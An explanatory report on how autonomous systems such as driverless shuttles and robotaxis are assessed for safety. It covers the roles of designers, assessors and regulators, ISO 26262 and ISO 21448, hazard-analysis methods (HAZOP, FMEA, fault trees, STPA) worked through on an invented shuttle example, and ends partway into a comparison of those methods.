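# Safety assessment of autonomous systems and how its results reach designers

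## Who builds, who assesses, and what do the words mean?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without a person directing each action. Driverless cars are the best-known kind, but drones, crewless ships and some trains are also included. Safety assessment means judging whether such a machine is safe enough for the use its makers intend. Engineers have done this for aircraft, railway signalling and chemical plants for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

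Designers are the people in the developing organisation who decide how to build the system, including its software and training data. Assessors are the people and bodies that judge the result. Some assessors work alongside the designers, and others work for a government. A finding protects people only if a designer changes something or someone with the power to do so takes the system out of service.

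### Why these machines are hard to assess

Safety engineering for ordinary cars relies heavily on the driver. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in the electrical and electronic parts of road vehicles, uses three ratings to decide how much protection a hazard needs: how bad the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people can still avert it, which the standard calls controllability. If a driver can simply brake, the hazard needs less protection. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for a vehicle without a driver. This understates the problem, because there is no driver to brake.

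Drivers also do jobs that no specification listed. They notice when the fog is too thick to set out, they treat yellow tape across a street as an order to keep out, and they pull over for a fire engine. Designers of a driverless vehicle have to build in these abilities, or the vehicle will lack them.

Keeping a person ready to take over helps less than one would hope. In March 2018 a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not predict her path correctly and did not slow down. The design relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over, but that person was looking at a phone.

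Public roads can't be fenced off the way a factory robot can. Koopman and Widen list several robotaxi incidents on these roads. One robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Each such event is rare, but there may be so many different rare hazards that together they make a substantial risk (statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed). In that case, fixing the ones that have turned up so far does little about the rest. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual response, which is to add a dedicated function for each gap discovered. Every addition makes the system more complex and gives the next assessor more to check.

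Part of the behaviour also comes from data. The software derived its rule for recognising a person from example images, so there is no written rule for an assessor to read. Koopman and Widen give the example that if the training data has too few people in yellow clothing, the software may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person.

Learned software also makes failure rates harder to estimate. For a brake pad, past failures are a fair guide to future ones. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues argue in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that this is not true of software, so nobody can calculate an expected failure rate. That seems too strong for a fleet running one fixed version of its software, since the operator can measure that fleet's failure rate. But developers keep changing the software, and every change puts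 the earlier measurement in doubt.

### A shuttle that must stop for pedestrians

In an invented example, a town orders a driverless shuttle to run between its railway station and its hospital, two kilometres along ordinary streets, at no more than 20 km/h. Cameras and a laser scanner cover the road ahead, trained software detects people, and the shuttle must stop for any pedestrian in its way. All the numbers that follow are also invented.

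A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as the shuttle moving towards a pedestrian it has not detected. This is a hazard even if the pedestrian jumps aside and is not hurt. A dirty lens is a possible cause of the hazard and a broken leg is the harm, though in everyday speech all three are called "hazards". ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a brake that does not respond. Low sun that blinds a working camera falls under ISO 21448, a companion standard for systems that work as built but still behave dangerously.

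*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian in its path once in 10,000 trips, and in one of every 50 such cases the pedestrian doesn't get out of the way. That is one collision in 500,000 trips, or about one every fourteen years at 100 trips a day. At the shuttle's speed, a collision is more likely to break bones than to kill.

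The designers find this too high and add a second laser scanner, which cuts missed detections to one in 100,000 trips. That leaves one collision in five million trips. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Judging it requires knowing how many machines will be in use. For a single shuttle, it means one collision in 137 years, but if the maker sells 200 shuttles, it means one every 250 days.

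How much residual risk is acceptable is a separate question. ISO 26262 refers to "valid societal moral concepts", which can't be used in a calculation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, is more specific. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. For the shuttle, the comparison would be a small bus with a driver on the same route.

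The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. For the shuttle, these are its one route, daylight, speeds up to 20 km/h, and no snow or heavy rain. With older machines, a person kept watch over such limits, as a pilot does by avoiding weather the aircraft cannot handle. The shuttle has nobody to do this, so it must detect that it has left its domain and then do something safe. Koopman and Widen argue that enforcing the limits therefore has to count as part of safety.

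Stopping is the usual response, but it is not always a good one. Thieme and colleagues describe a robotaxi that stopped on San Francisco's streetcar tracks in September 2022 and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee came and moved it. If the shuttle stops across the hospital's ambulance entrance in a cloudburst, it creates a new hazard even though it is doing what its designers intended.

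*Verification* is checking that the system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* is checking that a system which meets them is safe and fit for its use. The shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h, assuming it takes half a second to react and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, to protect standing passengers. So the designers write a *safety requirement*, a condition the design must meet to keep the hazard under control. It states that the shuttle must detect any pedestrian in its path from at least 12 metres away. They set up dummies on a test track, and the shuttle passes verification by detecting every one of them from 12 metres.

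Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 5 metres ahead of an autonomous shuttle. The shuttle detects the child at once and brakes as designed, but is still doing 15 km/h when it hits. It met its requirement for detection at 12 metres, but the child appeared at 5. The design also needed a requirement to slow to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, because the shuttle can stop from that speed in under 3 metres.

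*Safe AI* (2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for a difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It traces the gap to unpredictable surroundings, complex systems, and the transfer of decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. Verification cannot find a semantic gap, because it takes the specification as given.

### Estimating the risk, and showing that the estimate still applies

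The figure of one collision in five million trips comes from a *risk assessment*, an estimate of how dangerous a design is. The estimate rests on assumptions about people, such as that one pedestrian in 50 does not get clear, and about the machine, such as that it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. *Safety assurance* is the work of showing that the system as built matches those assumptions. Thieme and colleagues draw this distinction and note that different bodies may do the two jobs.

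This division of labour can let errors through. Suppose a consultant does the shuttle's risk assessment in spring, and in autumn the purchasing department switches to cheaper brake pads that slow the shuttle at only 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance grows from 8 metres to more than 10, which uses up over half of the margin. The consultant's arithmetic is still correct, but it no longer applies to the shuttle being built. An assurance team that has the list of assumptions will catch this in an afternoon of braking tests, but a team that received only the final figure has no particular reason to test the brakes.

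### Who the assessors are

The design team's own safety engineers see the most. They can read the code, inspect the training data and attend the meetings where design changes, such as cheaper brake pads, are proposed. They can get a requirement changed when that only means editing a document. Their power to stop a change depends on their managers, who usually have a launch date to meet. They also need to be involved early enough, and Thieme and colleagues remark that risk specialists often are not.

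Companies also have independent internal reviewers, and ISO 26262 requires more independence as the risk rises. For lesser hazards, the reviewer only has to be someone other than the person who did the work. For more serious hazards, the reviewer must come from a different team, and for the most dangerous, from a department with its own management and budget or from another organisation. These reviewers can see whatever the company has on file, but they learn less about the conversations behind the documents. They can withhold their acceptance, which has commercial consequences. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, most contracts with suppliers of car electronics demand compliance with ISO 26262, so a supplier that falls short is in breach. The EU regulation also requires periodic independent audits of the manufacturer's processes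 and suggests one every two years.

Hired outside assessors see only what the contract and the client let them see. They can refuse to sign, but that stops nothing unless someone else requires their signature. In the EU, technical services play a comparable role. These testing bodies examine the manufacturer's documents, perform or witness tests, and report to the authority. In January 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, proposed giving outside assessors a formal role too, in a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025) explains that applicants would have had to submit an independent assessment of the technology and of the company's safety management system, the processes and responsibilities by which it controls safety risks. NHTSA planned to draw on the assessor's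 views in judging each application, but it has since withdrawn the proposal.

Approval authorities are the public bodies whose permission a company needs before it can sell or operate a system. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must open its safety analyses for inspection, at approval and afterwards, but the authority only spot-checks them and runs tests on a track and in real traffic. If it finds major failings in the company's safety management system, with no immediate remedy, it must withdraw the certificate for that system and may also withdraw the vehicle's approval.

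An authority can also stop part of an operation. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, from the state's freeways by adding a restriction to the company's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives the grounds. Three of the taxis had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the department had found that earlier corrective measures were not keeping Waymo's vehicles out of such zones. Another taxi had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a driver's video of it spread on social media. The department did not need access to Waymo's software to establish any of this. To return to the freeways, however, Waymo must show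 that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, and judging that will require much more evidence than a video.

NHTSA can investigate vehicles already on the road and require a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

Accident investigators become involved last and may understand a failure in the most depth, because they can spend a year or more on a single event. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board timed the Tempe car's detection of the pedestrian to a tenth of a second. Such findings depend on recorded data, and Thieme and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a "black box" in autonomous systems to provide it. The Board cannot halt the use of a system itself, but it issues recommendations, and others decide whether to follow them.

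With so many parties involved, each can assume that another is handling a given risk. *What's my role?* (2024) warns that the nearest human operator may bear all the blame after an accident. It proposes defining the tasks and possible liability of everyone involved, including safety engineers, early in the system's life.

### The price of independence

People are poor judges of their own work. Thieme and colleagues report a view from an earlier workshop that technical specialists are optimists by nature, which makes it harder for them to check their own machine. Financial pressure and deadlines also make this harder. An outsider has no stake in the design and can ask questions the team has stopped asking.

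But the outsider also knows less. Some regulators stay out of development projects to avoid favouring any particular solution, and Thieme and colleagues observe that this can leave them with gaps in their knowledge of the technology. Britain's railway regulators and the Norwegian Maritime Authority get involved early instead. They learn more that way, but they may later have to judge a design that they helped to shape.

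Norway eases the problem by putting the burden of proof on the applicant. At the workshop that Ramos and colleagues documented, an official of the maritime directorate explained that applicants must show that any unconventional ship design is at least as safe as a conventional one. This spares the authority from doing the analysis itself, but the authority still needs people who understand the machine well enough to judge the proof. The EU regulation requires its assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and able to relate their work to cybersecurity. The 2022 text of that clause does not mention machine learning.

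### From analysis to service and back

Carmakers have traditionally presumed a vehicle safe once it goes into series production. Koopman and Widen point out that any defect found later then counts as a lapse in development or manufacturing. When there are many rare hazards, some will always remain at launch, so assessment has to continue afterward. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, already requires feedback from the field. A draft UN regulation would require audited safety management systems that cover the full life cycle (UN News, 2026). Under the terms the United Nations (2026) set out in July, the regulation counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

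The work runs in a cycle. Analysts look for hazards before the shuttle has moved, and the designers change the design to address what they find. Engineers test the result. The developer then argues, in a document called a safety case, that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route, and an authority approves it or sends it back. The town operates the shuttle, in-service monitoring collects data on how it behaves, and what the operator learns goes to the analysts, who begin again. Any of these stages can reveal the danger to the child behind the parked van. Addressing it during the analysis takes one more requirement, but if it is first discovered in service, the shuttle may already have hit someone.

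## How does a hazard analysis find what could go wrong?

The analysts start work before there is a shuttle to observe, so they rely on a description of what it should do, some drawings, and their experience with other vehicles. If they simply listed everything that worried them, the list would depend on who was in the room, and nobody could tell from reading it what was missing. ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis but gives little help with identifying the hazards. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), a paper on a driverless vehicle that shields motorway roadworks, quotes a review that criticizes the standard for its "lack of guidance on hazard identification and elimination".

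Engineers have several methods for making the search more systematic. In HAZOP, analysts start from a function, in FMEA from a part that breaks, in fault tree analysis from an accident, and in STPA from the commands that control the machine. All four can be applied to the shuttle's "stop for a pedestrian" function, which calls for braking at 3 metres per second squared. As before, the shuttle's numbers are invented.

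### HAZOP: one guide word at a time

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, the analysts apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "more" to something the system is meant to do. Chemical engineers devised the method for pipes and vessels, where "no flow" and "more pressure" are easy to picture. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, lists it among the techniques that automotive safety engineers have typically used. A small group takes one word at a time and works out what the deviation would look like, what could cause it and whom it would hurt. An hour on the shuttle might produce this:

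| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The shuttle does not brake | The software does not recognise a person in a wheelchair | Collision at 20 km/h |
| Late | Braking starts one second late | Overloaded computer | The shuttle hits a person 12 metres ahead at about 11 km/h |
| Less | The shuttle brakes at only 1 metre per second squared | Wet leaves on the road | The shuttle hits a person 12 metres ahead at about 13 km/h |
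| More | The shuttle brakes at 7 metres per second squared | Error in scaling the brake command | Standing passengers fall |
| Other than | The shuttle brakes for a plastic bag | The software takes the bag for a person | A cyclist runs into the back of the shuttle |
| Intermittent | The shuttle stops, then sets off again | The software loses track of a person who bends down | The shuttle pushes the person over |

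The "late" row gives the designers a limit they can use immediately. The detection distance exceeds the stopping distance by 4 metres, which the vehicle covers in about 0.7 seconds at 20 km/h, so all delays beyond the half-second reaction time must total less than 0.7 seconds. A group focused on pedestrians would probably have missed the "more" and "other than" rows, where a passenger and a cyclist are harmed rather than the pedestrian.

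Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, applied guide words to a real design, in which sensors around a depot guide driverless delivery vans between loading docks, washing bays and chargers. Using four guide words (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent), they identified eight hazardous events, with causes ranging from failed brakes to an unavailable emergency stop. Guide words help people think of deviations, but people still decide which consequences to write down. All eight events end with a van hitting a pedestrian, and none is a collision between vehicles, even though the vans share the depot with human-driven vehicles.

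The method does not include a check of the arithmetic either. The vans must stop if they lose contact with the control system for more than 3 seconds. Pandey and colleagues justify this limit by calculating that a van at 15 mph (24 km/h) covers 10 metres in that time, which is as far as its own sensors reach. It actually covers 20 metres. A reviewer who redid the calculation would catch the error, but only because the paper gives the reasoning along with the limit.

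### FMEA: from the broken part upwards

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each way each part on the parts list can fail and trace the effect up to the whole vehicle. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. Multiplying the scores gives the *risk priority number*, which runs from 1 to 1,000 and helps the team decide which failures to address first.

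| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Film of dirt on the lens | Late or missed detection | 9 | 6 | 7 | 378 |
| Computer | Overheats and slows down | Late braking | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| Brake valve | Sticks closed | No braking | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Door motor | Jams | Passengers wait for a technician | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

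The dirty lens ranks highest because it happens often and the shuttle cannot detect it, though it is not the most severe failure. If the designers add a self-check that compares the picture's sharpness with its usual value, the detection score might fall from 7 to 2, which would lower the risk priority number from 378 to 108.

The last two rows show a flaw in the ranking. A stuck brake valve and a jammed door both get 60, although only the stuck valve is likely to kill somebody. The scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats a 10 as twice as bad as a 5, which nobody has established. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, dropped the number from their joint FMEA handbook and replaced it with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

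Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits brakes, wiring and other parts that fail in known ways. But analysts consider one failure at a time, so the worksheet leaves out combinations such as a dirty lens and a faulty scanner. It also leaves out hazards that arise when no part has failed, such as software mistaking a crouching person for a litter bin. Hazards of this kind are typical of components that learn from data.

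### Fault trees: from the accident downwards

A fault tree handles combinations. The analysts write the accident, or the failure just before it, at the top. They work out what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeat this for each answer until they reach events whose frequency they can estimate. If any one of several events is enough, an OR gate joins them. If all of them have to happen together, an AND gate does. For a shuttle with a main detector and a backup, the tree is small:

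- The shuttle does not stop for a pedestrian (OR)
  - The brakes fail: 1 in 10 million
  - Neither detector reports the pedestrian (AND)
    - The main detector misses: 1 in 10,000
    - The backup misses: 1 in 100

These new figures are per occasion when the shuttle has to stop for someone, not per trip. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the events are independent, and approximately add at an OR gate if they are small. Both detectors miss together once in a million occasions (1/10,000 × 1/100), and the brakes add 0.1 in a million, for a total of 1.1 in a million.

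The multiplication is valid only if the backup is no more likely to miss when the main detector has missed. Fog, low sun or a lorry throwing up mud can blind both at once. Suppose 5% of the main detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the backup:

| How the shuttle fails to stop | Calculation | Per million occasions |
|---|---|---|
| One cause blinds both detectors | 5% × 1/10,000 | 5.00 |
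| The detectors miss for separate reasons | 95% × 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 0.95 |
| The brakes fail | 1/10,000,000 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 6.05 |

The shuttle is now more than five times as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested, though no component has become any worse. The tree also lets the designers compare remedies before they buy anything:

| Change to the design | Failures to stop per million occasions |
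|---|---|
| None | 6.05 |
| Brakes that never fail | 5.95 |
| Backup ten times as reliable | 5.20 |
| Main detector twice as reliable | 3.08 |
| Shared causes cut from 5% to 1% | 2.09 |

Designers should look for a backup that fails for different reasons from the main sensor, because just choosing a much better backup barely helps. A second laser scanner of the same make on the same mast is vulnerable to the same mud, glare and software bugs as the first. A radar at the other end of the bumper shares fewer of these vulnerabilities.

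The 5% matters most and is the hardest figure to estimate. In a million occasions, the main detector would miss about 100 pedestrians. The backup would also miss about six of those, compared with one if the two failed independently. Few developers will have observed a million such occasions before launch, so in practice an engineer makes an educated guess. It's worth recalculating the tree with several guesses to see whether the choice of design depends on them.

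*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from aviation. The maker of an airliner's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke from such an event, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not move to direct smoke out of the cabin. On a fault tree, "battery malfunctions" and "smoke removal fails" would look like two separate events under an AND gate.

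Leveson and Thomas also object that the calculation assumes that failures occur at random with a stable probability, and that software and people do not fail that way. This is partly right for the shuttle, because "1 in 10,000" describes a particular version of the software on a particular mix of days, and a foggy November would change it. But a fault tree is useful even without numbers, because the designers can see that a brake failure is enough on its own, and that fog may be too.

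### Harm without any failure

According to Leveson and Thomas, an anti-theft device once brought Washington State's car ferries to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as parked cars do on a moving ferry. Nobody could drive the disabled cars off, and the ferries could not run again until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as its designers intended, so a search for broken parts would not have found the cause.

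ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, and engineers disagreed about what counted as one. According to Monkhouse, some took "malfunctioning behaviour" to include anything unintended that the system does, while many took it to mean only component faults and systematic failures such as software errors. The difference became a problem once cars began to brake and steer based on data from their own sensors. Under the narrower reading, a sensor that works as built but cannot detect objects through fog has not malfunctioned, and no standard covered it. In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization published a specification for such cases, which it has since replaced with a full standard, ISO 21448.

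Suppose fog cuts the distance at which the shuttle's camera detects people from 12 metres to 6. At 20 km/h the shuttle cannot stop in that distance, and it is still moving at about 12 km/h when it hits a person standing in its path. Under ISO 21448, fog is a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns a system's limitation into dangerous behaviour. The shuttle's operational design domain excludes snow and heavy rain but does not mention fog, so the analysis has found a gap. The designers can exclude fog from the domain, add a radar, or have the shuttle slow to 15 km/h, from which it stops in 5 metres. Excluding fog and slowing down both require the shuttle to measure how far it can see, a new function with its own hazards.

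The standard suggests using prior knowledge, field data and lessons from earlier projects to find triggering conditions. Unlike the parts of a system, the possible variations in weather, road layouts and human behaviour can't be listed in full, and their combinations multiply quickly. Monkhouse calls knowing when to stop searching a hugely important research question, but one too large for her thesis.

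### STPA: from the commands

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s. It treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens when whatever should keep the machine within safe limits gives the wrong command, or when the right command has no effect. A broken part is only one possible cause of either. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps.

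The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to anyone. They then list the states of the whole shuttle that could lead to a loss:

- H1: The shuttle comes too close to a person.
- H2: The shuttle throws its passengers about.
- H3: The shuttle blocks an emergency route.

"Brake failure" does not belong on the list of hazards because it is a cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards.

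The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system. The town's transport office sets rules for a remote operator. The operator can halt the shuttle or release it, and the driving software commands the brakes and the motor. Information flows back up from the wheels, cameras and scanners. Each controller acts on its *process model*, the information it currently holds about the thing it controls. The operator's model comes from a video picture and the software's from the detectors, and either model can be wrong.

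In the third step the analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways. For "brake", the results might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path | H1 |
| Given | The software brakes to a standstill across the ambulance entrance | H3 |
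| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes more than 0.7 seconds late when a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes while a pedestrian is still in front | H1 |

Each line has to state the situation, because braking can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. The opposite of each line is a requirement, for example that the software must not release the brakes while a pedestrian is still in front. Nobody can prove that the analysts have thought of every situation in which to apply the four categories, even if the categories themselves are "provably complete", as Leveson and Thomas say.

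The last step is to work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect. The resulting *loss scenarios* are short stories:

- The shuttle has stopped for a man who bends down to tie his shoe. The detectors no longer report anyone, the software treats "no report" as "path clear", and it releases the brakes.
- The remote operator releases the shuttle on the basis of a video picture that is two seconds old. In those two seconds the pedestrian has stepped back into the road.
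- The software commands the brakes in time, but the wheels slide on wet leaves.
- The software commands the brakes as soon as a child appears from behind a parked van. This is too late, because nothing in the design ties the shuttle's speed to how much of the road its sensors can see.

The designers can use the first story to derive a requirement that the shuttle remain stopped until it has positive evidence of a clear path. The last story is the accident that the shuttle's verification tests missed, and it leads to the missing rule about slowing down beside parked vehicles. STPA does not guarantee that analysts will find this rule, since somebody still has to think of the van, and a good HAZOP group could also find it from the word "late". But STPA requires analysts to explain why the software's information might be wrong or incomplete, which makes hidden pedestrians harder to overlook.

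Building scenarios is the step that depends most on imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### The scale of a full analysis

The hazard analysis of just one function of a slow shuttle fills several tables. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) applied STPA to a fully automated car that the German car parts maker Continental was developing. They identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios.

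In one strand of the analysis, the accident is that the car loses its steering on a highway and hits something moving ahead of it. The hazard is that the car has lost steering control because it received a wrong torque value. The driving computer sends a *trajectory*, a planned series of positions and speeds, to the controller for the steering, brakes and engine. One unsafe control action that can lead to the hazard is failing to provide a valid trajectory while the car is going too fast on a highway. In one scenario this happens because communication with the company's servers has broken down and the computer receives wrong signals. From this scenario Abdulkhaleq and colleagues derive a requirement that the computer shall receive correct data from the servers without delay.

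No designer can meet that requirement, because no radio link is perfect. A usable version would state what the car must do when the data stop arriving. The depot vans' rule of stopping after 3 seconds without contact does this, although 3 seconds is the wrong limit.

The count of 176 hazards far exceeds the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommended a year later, largely because many entries include a cause, such as the wrong torque value, where their handbook would have a single hazard, "loss of steering control". Another team could have divided the same dangers into 10 hazards or 500, so the count doesn't show how dangerous the car was or how thorough the team had been. The 129 scenarios, almost five for each unsafe control action, are a better guide to the work, since somebody has to consider each one and decide what to do. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues call the method "effective and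 efficient", but they don't report working hours or compare it with another method on the same car.

Teams can also combine the methods. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) used HAZOP, FMEA and STPA on a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, a much smaller task than driving. They derived 5 overall safety goals and 73 detailed requirements. Tracking which requirement addresses which hazard is tedious at this scale, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to help.

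### Rating the hazards

STPA does not rank hazards, and nobody can give 176 hazards equal attention. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues therefore rated their hazards with the ISO 26262 scheme. The scheme combines a hazard with a driving situation and grades severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure to that situation from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequent), and controllability from C0 (easy) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

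The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the sum of the three grades determines the level, provided none of them is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For anything lower, the standard requires only ordinary quality management (QM). ISO 21448 proposes the same scheme for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

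Exposure is how likely the situation is, such as a pedestrian being on the road ahead. The rating does not depend on how often the fault itself occurs. The resulting level determines how rigorously the designers must work to keep the fault rare. They may meet a demanding level with two redundant parts, each built to a lower level, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent, an assumption that failed in the fault tree.

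The ratings depend heavily on judgement, and companies usually keep them confidential. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete set for the roadworks vehicle, which follows a road crew along the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board. Experts from the companies and universities involved settled severity and controllability entirely by discussion. They were not always consistent. When a passing car could hit the vehicle at a high speed difference, they usually rated the severity S3. They gave the same reason for a display showing the wrong operating mode but rated it S2, which lowered the level from B to A.

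Rating hazards one by one also misses their combined risk. Koopman and Widen observe that carmakers in practice try to make sure no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk. If each of 176 hazards caused one serious collision per million hours of driving, and that rate were acceptable for any one of them, together they would still cause one about every 5,700 hours.

### Controllability without a driver

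Controllability entered car safety through DRIVE, a series of European research projects in the early 1990s. In Monkhouse's example of its use, an engine controller must not exceed the acceleration the driver has asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second, because a driver can cope with anything milder by lifting off the pedal or braking. The limits come from expert judgement, which she considers defensible because the industry's products have changed slowly and their controls have hardly changed for a century.

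When there is no driver, the simplest approach is to give every hazardous event the worst controllability grade, C3, as Abdulkhaleq and colleagues did at Continental. They rated the loss of steering on a highway S3, E3 and C3, which add up to 9 and so give ASIL C. This approach is cautious, but it leaves only severity and exposure to distinguish between hazards, so each has more influence on the result. Stolte and colleagues rated a similar steering fault E4 instead of E3 for journeys in which a person drives the roadworks vehicle by road to the site, and this gave ASIL D.

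For that vehicle's driverless operation, Stolte and colleagues took into account the ability of people nearby to avoid harm. In one of their cases, the vehicle approaches a broken-down car on the hard shoulder with a person standing in front of it, and does not react. They rated severity S2 because the vehicle is slow, exposure E2 because such obstacles turn up about once a week, and controllability C1 because the person can easily step aside. These add up to 5, so detecting people in the vehicle's path needs only ordinary quality management. With C3, the same case would have been ASIL A.

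The controllability grade can change the shuttle's ASIL. A collision would probably break bones (S2), and there are pedestrians on the route every day (E4). ISO 26262's guidance sets C1 at 99% or more of people being able to avoid the harm, C2 at 90% or more, and C3 at anything less. In the earlier example, one pedestrian in 50 does not get clear, so 98% do, which gives C2 and ASIL B. But this shuttle serves a hospital. If a tenth of the people crossing its route use crutches or a walking frame, the grade could easily be C3 and the level ASIL C. At walking pace, most people can realistically be expected to step aside, but this is still an odd reason to relax the demands on a detector, since it makes safety depend partly on the potential victim.

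Pedestrian access and speed largely determine the depot vans' ratings too. Pandey and colleagues rate every safety goal QM or ASIL A when people are kept out and speeds stay below 10 mph (16 km/h). When people walk freely and vans travel at up to 25 mph, they require ASIL C for the depot's sensors but only ASIL B for the vans' own obstacle detection and brakes, because they reason that automatic emergency braking makes the situation partly controllable. But emergency braking depends on that obstacle detection and those brakes, so it cannot help if either fails.

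*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two substitutes for the driver's skill. *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to react. The hope that pedestrians will step aside depends on it, because they must first realise that the shuttle is not going to stop. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe state in time. It has four classes, from T0 for a seamless handover to T3 for no workable fallback. The evidence for a class must include how quickly the fallback starts, how often it succeeds and where the vehicle ends up.

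Shinde and colleagues distinguish the class that the designers claim from the class that tests support in a given place and situation. Suppose the shuttle's designers claim T1 because the shuttle can pull over to the kerb after a computer fault. Outside the hospital, parked cars line the kerb, so the shuttle can only stop in its lane, which is T2. If the two classes differ by one, as here, the designers must qualify the claim, gather more evidence or keep the shuttle out of that street. If they differ by two or more, the claim is invalid for that situation unless the designers change the design or the operational design domain. Shinde and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for the classes and leave these to be calibrated for each type of vehicle and setting.

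## Which hazard analysis methods find more, and at what cost?

Only a few researchers have applied several methods to the same machine and compared the results. The findings tend to favour STPA, particularly for software, but the evidence is thin, and novices need more time to use STPA. A team with money to spare would probably gain more from a second analyst using a different method than from choosing the single best method.

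### Three methods, two hours each

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) comes closest to a fair comparison. At the University of Stuttgart in late 2014, the researchers split 21 students into three groups of seven and trained each group in fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Each group then used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of another aircraft on a collision course. The groups rotated so that each method was also used once on each system. Groups had two hours per task to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

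| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

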